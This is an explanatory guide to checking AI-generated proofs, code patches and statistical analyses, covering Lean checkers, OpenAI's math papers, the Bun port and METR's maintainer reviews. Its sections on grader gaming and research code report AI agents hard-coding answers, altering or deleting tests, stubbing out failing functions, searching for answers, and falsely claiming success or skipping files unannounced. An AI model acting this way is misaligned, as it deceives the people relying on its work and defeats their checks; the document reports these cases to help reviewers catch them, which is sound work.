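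Breitner responded by having Claude write, under his supervision, a checker called con-leche and a proof that it is correct. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, by this proof, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A proof of False could have no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one if set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. The guarantee is partly circular because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. Con-leche's compiler could also contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, because a single compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. He also proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

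The Riemann proof was these checkers' first famous case. Sutherland reports that con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes and nanoda in about 28. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict because they did not yet support one data type in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche supported it. By November 21, when the Lean and Mathlib communities issued their statement, the official kernel, con-ron and several other independent checkers had also accepted the proof. The communities certified both the theorem's statement and its proof about a day after Alpöge released them.

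The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain after these checks: Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, comparator is correct, no bug affects every checker at once, and the reviewer's statement contains no human error. These assumptions leave little room for doubt about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof of the classification of finite simple groups is still open to doubt about the statement until somebody has read the definitions.

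### Papers that come with Lean code

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased AI model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The others had no such check, and OpenAI warned in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

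Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. The three papers are under 1% of the roughly 400 without Lean code, but this is only a minimum error rate because it counts only papers in which someone had found and reported an error.

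Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked, either. Buzzard counted 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but which is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. It published the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished. On November 12, he noted that nobody had yet systematically asked the four questions about many of the papers.

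Even when the Lean code does prove the main theorem, it may prove it by a different route from the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The factorization can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem now had a formal proof, and the written argument was as wrong as before.

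Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much larger case, OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They take no position on whether the paper's lemma is wrong. They argue that the Lean code supports the final theorem, but that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

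They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, even harder than deciding for every program whether it stops. That result covers all possible texts, and a mathematician can still compare one lemma with one piece of code. The authors made such a comparison, and an AI model they asked to look for discrepancies in the lemma found the missing derivative in under four minutes. Someone who wants to cite only the main theorem can rely on the Lean proof once the four questions have good answers, but someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check whether the code proves that lemma too.

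### Proofs in ordinary prose

Many AI-generated proofs are still written in prose, so an expert has to read the argument. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and "linear time" means that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. They credit an OpenAI model with all the main ideas and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discusses the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

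Running the algorithm could not have replaced that work. Each answer is easy to check, because computer scientists have long known how to confirm in linear time that a given spanning tree has the lowest total weight. But such tests cover only the networks that someone tries, so a proof is needed to show that the algorithm always succeeds and never takes longer than promised. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree paper and also had help from OpenAI's models, comes with Lean files for its shortest-path results, so readers can start with the statements.

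When an AI system produces prose proofs in bulk, expert reading soon becomes the bottleneck. An early study by Google DeepMind and university mathematicians measured how much of it a large batch needed. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave an AI agent named Aletheia 700 problems from a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them marked as open. Aletheia included an AI verifier that read the prose proofs, and it passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and reached a verdict on the other 200:

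| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers that the AI verifier accepted were wrong. Of the 63 correct ones, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. This usually happened because Aletheia misinterpreted notation. It had not received the definitions on the database's website, and it confused different technical meanings of the same word, such as two kinds of convolution. In one case, Aletheia solved the problem as Erdős had worded it, and the website had copied his wording accurately, but outside experts found that the wording itself was flawed.

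The study also shows that expert readers can disagree about whether a prose proof is complete. Five mathematicians graded one answer in which an important step rested on "standard comparison theorems". Four thought the step was standard enough to accept, but the fifth thought it was not rigorous. They still disagreed after arguing about it, so the team used a proof from another run. A formal proof would have avoided this disagreement, because Lean would have required the step in full.

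The share of flawed answers describes a system from 2025 and is surely out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was releasing results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. But better models may not misread fewer problems. A more capable system can still answer the wrong version of an ambiguous question, and its proof of that version is more likely to be correct and therefore to pass a check. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification cannot help with this difficulty.

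Other groups have since run similar searches on a larger scale. *Bolzano* (2026) describes 3,800 automated attempts at open questions from research papers, which produced a few hundred solutions. The team sent these to the researchers who had posed the questions, some of whom plan to include them in revised versions of their papers. These researchers are probably best placed to notice if a question was misread, but reviewing the solutions is work they had not planned to do.

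### Explanation and importance

A reader who accepts a formal proof knows that the theorem is true but may not know why. Buzzard has a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. After Anthropic formalized it, he said his project would continue because he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document through which people could explore the modern proof. Anthropic's 13.4 million lines do neither, and they follow an older proof. Xena's post on *FLT* concludes that the work adds essentially nothing mathematically, since number theorists were already sure that the theorem was true. The work is interesting because it shows how much mathematics AI can now formalize.

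The Riemann proof differs in that it settled an open question. Here too, the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas. The checkers had confirmed every step but had not identified which steps contained those ideas.

A checker also can't establish whether a result is new. The longest and hardest task for Feng and colleagues was working out whether each problem was the intended one and whether somebody had already solved it. At one stage they believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new, but they eventually counted only four. One "open" problem had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to have noticed that they were answering Erdős. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

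The four that survived were not important either. The team's experts thought that none was enough for a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises. A problem's fame is not a reliable guide to its importance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of a famous conjecture whose two-dimensional case, the one most experts care about, remains wide open.

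## Checking code and bug fixes

Most AI-written code comes without a formal proof, so reviewers rely mainly on tests, which leave open how the code behaves on inputs that nobody tried. A bug fix is one of the easier things to check, because somebody has already seen the code fail. The bug report usually includes an input that produces a wrong result, and the reviewer can work from there:

1. Reproduce the failure by running the old code on that input. A reviewer who can't reproduce it has no way to tell whether a patch cures it.
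2. Turn the input and its correct answer into a test, and confirm that the old code fails it.
3. Apply the AI's patch, the set of changes it proposes.
4. Run the new test and all the old ones, which show whether the patch has broken something that used to work.
5. Try inputs that the AI has not seen.
6. Read the change, including any edits to the tests.

Running a new test only on the patched code is not enough, because a test that also passes on the old code is no evidence that the patch fixed anything. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that automates this check by running an AI agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines AI agents' attempts to speed up slow code and finds that in most of the accepted fixes, the tests also pass on the unfixed code. Such tests may confirm that the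 code still gives the right answers, but they can't show that it got faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test.

AI agents often change code without adding a test. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,387 pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase, in which AI agents altered Java or Python code. About half left the tests unchanged. Projects accepted 77% of those, compared with 62% of the ones that changed tests, possibly because the requests without test changes were smaller or safer. Even so, reviewers of a bug fix should expect to write the failing test themselves.

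### Two patches that pass the same test

Suppose a research group has a short Python function for the median, the middle value of a list once the list is in order:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item at the halfway position. That is correct for a list of odd length. A list of even length has two middle values, and the median is their average, but the function returns the larger one. A user reports that the median of 3, 1, 4, 2 comes out as 3 when it should be 2.5. The old tests all use lists of odd length, so they pass.

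The reviewer writes a test for the reported list, confirms that it fails, and receives two patches. Patch A adds two lines at the top of the function:

```python
    if values == [3, 1, 4, 2]:
        return 2.5
```

Patch B replaces the last line of the function:

```python
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 0:
        return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
    return s[m]
```

Both patches pass the new test and all the old ones. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs a check that works on lists whose median nobody has calculated. One such check is to reverse the sign of every number in a list, which must also reverse the sign of the median.

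| Check | Old code | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 3, 1, 4, 2 is 2.5 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Old tests, all on lists of odd length | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Random list 5, 9, 2, 8, then the same list with signs reversed | 8 and −5: fails | 8 and −5: fails | 6.5 and −6.5: passes |

A program can generate thousands of such lists. If half of them have an even length and none contains repeated numbers, patch A has a 50% chance of passing each test and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. Random testing is less likely to find rare faults. If a function fails only on lists with more than a million items, a generator that makes only short lists will never trigger the failure.

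A reviewer reading patch A would have spotted the special case in seconds, but special cases are much harder to spot in a change of several thousand lines. An AI system can also write a special case without seeing the test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes agents that hard-code an answer from a worked example in the task. The unseen inputs should therefore differ from anything in the bug report.

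### Sources of ground truth for code

An existing test suite records answers that people have already worked out, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to test, such as lists of odd length. A reviewer can find out how much the suite would catch by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, a patch with the same mistake could pass.

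When new code is supposed to do the same job as an older program, such as an analysis script that an AI system has translated into another language, a laboratory can run both versions on the same data and compare the results. Any input can serve as a test case, including random data. Two correct programs may differ in the last decimal places because they add numbers in a different order, so the reviewer should decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate. The bigger drawback is that the comparison won't reveal bugs the new code has copied from the old program.

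A reviewer can check properties that must always hold, such as the rule about signs, without recorded answers or an older program. But wrong code can also satisfy such a property. Suppose patch C returns the mean for every list of even length. The mean of 3, 1, 4, 2 is 2.5, which is also the median, so patch C passes the new test. It also passes the old tests and obeys the rule about signs on every list. But it fails a second property, that at least half the values must be no larger than the median and at least half must be no smaller. For 1, 2, 3, 10, patch C returns 4, and only one of the four values is that large. The reviewer needs to check both properties because the original buggy code satisfies the second but breaks the rule about signs.

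A formal specification goes further, because a proof can then show that the code meets it for every input. Breitner's proof about the con-leche checker is an example. A specification can easily leave something out, though. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. For most research scripts, a full proof would take more effort than the script is worth, and checking a few well-chosen properties is a reasonable substitute.

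### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had repeatedly occurred in Bun. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

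The test suite made this possible. It is written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it contains 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The failures also served as a to-do list. Within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner still had plenty to check. When told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner then made it a rule that reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. The reviewers were other copies of Claude, at least two for each change, so Sumner checked whether they were catching real discrepancies and read much of the old and new code side by side. Before accepting the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped, and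 tried several commands by hand.

The new version passed every test but had 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. In one, the port still contained a placeholder value, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. In another, a necessary step was inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of release builds. The code therefore worked only in the debugging version, so a reviewer should test the version that people will use.

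The port also shows that an older program isn't always a reliable standard for checking a new one, so someone has to decide which is right when they disagree. Claude had copied an indexing error from the Zig code, and the lower filename limit let users trigger it. One old test expected Bun to give up on very deeply nested data. The Rust version used less memory and could read the data, so it failed the test.

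Since the port, Sumner's team has been *fuzzing* Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the figure of 19 includes only regressions that people had noticed. But there is some outside evidence that the port works. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Most research groups have much less thorough test suites than Bun's, so they should not expect a similar rewrite to go as smoothly.

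### Code that passes tests but is not acceptable

The nonprofit evaluator METR has twice compared code that passes tests with code that a software project would accept. In the first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from an earlier study of how AI affects developers' speed and had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests, which the human developers had written for their own solutions, and 38% of its attempts passed.

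METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts, and none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the task had taken a person. Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing patches were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time.

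In a second, much larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written to fix issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues whose automated grader runs tests on each patch. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without being told who had written it.

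The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, so the decision depends partly on the reviewer. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Across all attempts, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, which give a 95% interval of about 54 to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

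When the maintainers rejected a patch, they chose among three main reasons: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Newer Claude models had fewer outright failures, and a larger share of their remaining problems were about quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

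Whether a rejection for quality matters depends on what the code is for. A researcher who plans to run a script once can accept clumsy formatting, but a group that will maintain the script for ten years probably can't. Patches that didn't solve the problem are a concern for both. Unlike in ordinary work, METR's agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so a reviewer who sends a patch back with comments may well get an acceptable one. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

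Good code can also fail tests. METR found this for only one of the 27 issues it checked, but the patches were not a random sample. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives an example from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, where a test required the exact wording of a new error message, so an equally correct fix with different wording would have failed. If a sensible-looking patch fails a test, the reviewer should read the test before concluding that the patch is wrong.

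The models METR tested are now old, and so is the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on the problems or their solutions. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, offers newer evidence. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its tasks and decided which faults would each be enough to fail a solution. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's figures from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed in 30.2% of attempts at the 50 hardest tasks, compared with 14.5% for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.8.

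One of FrontierCode's tasks shows what a maintainer may object to in code that works. The agent had to send all warnings through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new destination.

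The FrontierCode figures don't include how many of the failed solutions would have passed ordinary tests, so they can't be compared directly with METR's. Anthropic has released stronger models since June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has moved to version 2.0. The rate of acceptable solutions is probably higher for the best current models, but even after it doubled from 14.5%, more than two-thirds of the attempts at the hardest tasks were unacceptable.

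### Grader gaming

The hard-coded median is grader gaming because patch A passes the test without repairing the function. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other forms in coding tasks, including copying an existing fix, altering the tests or their expected answers, and tailoring code to the tests that the agent can see. Developers often train coding models by rewarding patches that pass a test suite, so a shortcut that passes gets the same reward as an honest solution. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that this is how models learned to take such shortcuts. When Gui gave models difficult problems in an environment that did not contain the answers, nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems.

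How often agents cheat on tests depends heavily on the circumstances. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave AI agents programming exercises with a defective test, told them not to get around it, and allowed them to report the problem instead. According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), 4% of agents broke the rule when they had seen only legitimate work by other agents, compared with 94% of those that had seen a colleague's shortcut accepted. Vaid had planted that shortcut, so 94% is not an everyday rate, but the result suggests that accepting one gamed patch is risky when other agents can read the project's history. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a successful shortcut in 84 trials and recognised every time that the test was faulty. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers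 a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The best defence against hard-coding is a set of hidden tests, because an agent can't write special cases for inputs it hasn't seen. The agent must not have access to the tests or to any existing copy of the correct fix. In its 2025 study, METR had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. Once a reviewer tells the agent which input failed, that input is no longer hidden, so the next patch has to be tested on a new one.

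Agents should not have write access to the tests that decide whether their work passes. If they need to add tests, the reviewer can run the patch against an untouched copy of the original tests and check that the number of tests has not fallen. The agent's summary is not a substitute for these checks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a failing test and then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but rerunning the tests usually takes little effort and shows whether the work passes.

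Reading the change can reveal faults that neither precaution catches. A reviewer should look for conditions that mention particular values, errors that the code silently ignores, and edits to files unrelated to the bug. FrontierCode automates part of this by limiting which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A reviewer can reasonably send back a large patch and ask for a smaller one.

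### Code written for research

Research code is often harder to test than other software because the researcher is running it to find an answer nobody knows yet. There may be no existing tests, older program or bug report to check it against. The code can also work correctly but on less data than the researcher thinks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user. If an analysis is supposed to cover 400 interviews, the reviewer should have the program list the files it read, and count them.

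Even with complete data and correct code, the program may answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. Suppose five people born in the same year marry at 22, 25, 29, 34 and 41, so their median age at marriage is 29. A survey that interviews them all at 30 records only the first three marriages, and the repaired median function returns 25 instead of 29. No test of the function would find this mistake, because 25 is the correct median of the three recorded ages.

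A test of the whole analysis could catch this error. The reviewer makes up a population with a known median, removes whatever the survey could not have recorded, and checks whether the analysis recovers that median. Here the analysis would return 25 instead of 29. Keeping the two unmarried people in the list as "later than 30" corrects the median to 29. But the test works only if the made-up population includes people who marry after the interview. If the same AI system writes both the analysis and the test data, it may omit them from both.

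## Checking a statistical analysis

A statistical analysis is a program applied to data, so the checks on code apply to it too. Rerunning the code can show whether the reported numbers follow from the data, but not whether the analytic choices suit the question.

### What a rerun can settle

A rerun takes little effort, so it makes sense to do one first, but it often fails to reproduce the original results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, cite a study in which rerunning 168 research teams' code on the same raw data reproduced their exact results only 52% of the time. Common causes of failure are random numbers that differ between runs, a newer version of a software package, and a step done by hand and never written down.

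A successful rerun proves much less than a failed one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents examine ten published studies from a management journal. The agents reproduced the main estimate of all ten, as precisely as the published materials allowed. They then tried other analyses they rated as defensible, and for two studies, none of these supported the published conclusion.

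### The order of checks

After the rerun, each check depends on the ones before it, so the order matters:

1. Look at the data as the program loads them.
2. Count the cases after every step.
3. Recompute the main figure independently.
4. Run the analysis on simulated data with a known answer.
5. Review the analytic choices.

Errors in loading data are common and easy to miss. Suppose the marriage survey uses the code 99 for "no answer", and the program reads it as an age. If 2% of people have that code, an average age of 30.3 becomes 31.7, which looks plausible, and rerunning the analysis gives the same result. A reviewer who lists the smallest and largest value in each column, or plots the column, will see the ages of 99.

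A plot can also show that a correct statistic is misleading. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, give the example of a correlation that depends on one extreme case. Their AI system, EDAgent, plots the data behind each finding, then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders the wording. In a test on 87 datasets, 93% of its reports got the top mark for comparing statistics with plots. This is weak evidence that the reports were right, because the model that graded them, GPT-5.1, had also helped to write them. But the procedure is sensible, and a person can follow it without the system.

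Some faults don't show up in a plot. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who asks an AI agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. A day with very few recorded steps may have been a quiet day, or the person may have taken off the watch that counts them. The data look the same in both cases, so somebody has to ask the wearer which it was.

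For the second check, the program should print the number of cases after it loads the data, after each exclusion, and after each merge of two files. A merge can silently duplicate people who appear twice in one of the files, and a filter can drop everyone with a missing value. In the finance study, Gao and Xiao had AI agents rebuild the data and main estimate of 324 papers. In 163 papers, the agents failed to reproduce the estimate and both case counts were available. The counts differed by more than 1% in 141 of these. Counts also differed in some successful reproductions, so a mismatch doesn't prove the result is wrong. Larger gaps in the count were weakly associated with larger gaps in the estimate.

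Someone can recompute the main figure independently by writing new code from the description of the method, without looking at the original code. An expert found the mixed-up mice in the Kosmos report this way. As with translated code, the reviewer sets the tolerance beforehand. Gao and Xiao audited a reproduction if it differed from the published estimate by more than 10% and by more than rounding could explain. They also forbade the auditor to look for alternative analyses that came closer to the published number. Without that rule, an AI agent could keep adjusting its analysis until the figures matched, and the match would mean little.

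A reviewer can test an analysis by running it on simulated data for which the correct answer is known, such as the made-up population in the marriage example. Often the most useful test is to simulate many datasets in which the treatment has no effect. The average estimate should then be close to zero, and by the usual convention only 5% of the estimates should be statistically significant.

One of the ten management-journal studies failed a test of this kind. The treatment had been assigned at random, so the agents could repeatedly reassign it at random, with no effect built in, and rerun the analysis each time. The estimates should have averaged zero, but they averaged about four-fifths of the published effect. The published model had not accounted for a difference between subgroups that existed before the treatment. When the agents accounted for it, the average fell to zero, and the estimate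 from the real data shrank by about 40% and was far from significant.

AI agents can also get the test itself wrong. One agent in the same project built a no-effect test that the real effect had contaminated, and another described an invalid procedure as a randomization test. Gao and Xiao say both errors would have produced plausible numbers, but a separate reviewing agent caught them.

The review of choices comes last because debating which model to fit is pointless if the program has misread the data. Zhu suggests asking about the world without using statistical terms. A researcher may not know whether the observations are independent, but will know whether the same person can appear twice, whether several patients came from one clinic, and how people were chosen for the treatment. The answers can reveal an error that the earlier checks could all miss.

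### Six mice and 6,000 cells

Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to three mice, leaves three others untreated, and measures one gene's activity in 1,000 cells from each mouse. An AI system compares the 3,000 treated cells with the 3,000 untreated ones. It finds that average activity is 0.2 standard deviations higher in the treated cells, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between cells.

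The *standard error* of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the study. For 6,000 independent cells, the standard error is √(1/3,000 + 1/3,000), or about 0.026, so the difference is almost eight standard errors from zero. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, is far below 0.001.

But the cells are not independent. Cells from one mouse share its genes, its cage and its history, so they resemble each other more than they resemble cells from another mouse. Suppose the correlation between two cells from the same mouse, ρ, is only 0.05. The variance of the average of m such cells is

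[m + m(m − 1)ρ] / m² = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m,

because the sum has m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of ρ. For independent cells it would be 1/m. Statisticians call the ratio of the two the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ 51.

The 6,000 cells therefore carry about as much information as 118 independent cells (6,000/51). The standard error is too small by a factor of about seven (√51). The correct value is 0.18, so the difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

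Even the figure of 118 overstates the evidence in one respect, because only six mice are available to show how much mice vary. The simplest sound analysis averages the cells of each mouse and compares the three averages in one group with the three in the other. With so few animals, the difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant, compared with about two in a large sample. If the mice vary as much as a correlation of 0.05 implies, the p-value is about 0.34.

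The laboratory needs more mice, because measuring more cells from the same six would hardly help. As m grows, the effective number of cells per mouse approaches 1/ρ, which is 20, so even a million cells from each of the six mice would provide only as much information as 120 independent cells.

Rerunning the analysis will return the same tiny p-value every time. An independent recomputation will too, if the second analyst also works from a description that treats cells as cases. The case count matches the expected 6,000, so checking it won't reveal the error unless someone asks what the cases are. Simulation can reveal the error, but only if the simulated mice differ from each other. The table shows how often each analysis would report a significant effect of a drug that does nothing.

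| Simulated data | Cells as cases | Mice as cases |
|---|---|---|
| All mice alike | 5% | 5% |
| Mice differ (ρ = 0.05) | About 78% | 5% |

An AI system that treats the cells as independent may well simulate them that way too.

The same error occurs in published research. In one of the ten management-journal studies, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the authors calculated standard errors as if it varied at a finer level. When the agents calculated them by area, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. The estimate was stable, and 95% of the alternative analyses gave an effect in the same direction, so the effect may be real. But the data are much weaker evidence for it than the paper suggested. *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations* (2026) raises the same problem in Tahoe-100M, a drug screen that measures individual cells.

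### Why honest analysts disagree

Treating the cells as independent was a mistake, as most statisticians would agree, but many other choices have no agreed answer. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (recounted in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*).

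Even careful, unbiased teams could disagree, because an analyst has to decide which other facts about a player to adjust for, how to model an event as rare as a red card, and whether to treat decisions by the same referee as independent. Each decision moves the estimate a little, and these changes can add up. The analysts' prior beliefs about the hypothesis were not strongly associated with their results.

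The split of 20 to nine somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because two teams with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 have nearly the same evidence but fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Other studies found disagreements that are harder to attribute to a threshold. When 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy on the same data, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. When 164 teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets, their estimates differed from each other by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. One team's 95% interval therefore shows only part of the uncertainty.

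### Many AI analysts on one dataset

The finance study took 343 researchers about 27 person-years. Such experiments take much less human labor with AI agents, which Bertran and colleagues used to run 4,946 analyses. They used three datasets: the red cards, a trial of AI help for programmers, and an American election survey. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other decisions itself. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

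The accepted analyses still disagreed. For the election survey, some found that people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely, while others found that their views fit less closely. The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many other variables to adjust for and how to combine election years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. They gave some agents neutral instructions and told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. In two further prompts, they instructed agents to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger prompt also included an instruction not to mention the search in the report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical prompt and the strongest one by 34 percentage points on the election survey and by 66 on the programming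 trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that had searched for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. This narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. The models are from 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. There is still good reason to ask for the prompts along with the code and data, as the paper recommends.

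Reviewers can also ask how many analyses the researcher ran. If 30% of sound analyses support a hypothesis, the chance that at least one of ten independent analyses supports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the researcher reports only that one, rerunning its code will reproduce the result perfectly but won't reveal the other nine.

Other experiments show why agreement between AI analysts can also mislead. Before the study of ten papers, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund. On trading volume, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the dollar value of trading also rises with the share price. The question "has volume grown?" did not specify how to measure volume, and the choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between the agents'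 estimates.

When 35 agents based on OpenAI models tested the same hypotheses, 34 of them counted shares. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, down from 10.7, but only because the agents tended to make the same choice. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, although 58% of the human teams in the original study had used a different method based on relative changes. The wording of the instructions may explain part of that. Still, if ten copies of one model agree, a reviewer should give that much less weight than agreement among ten independent analyses.

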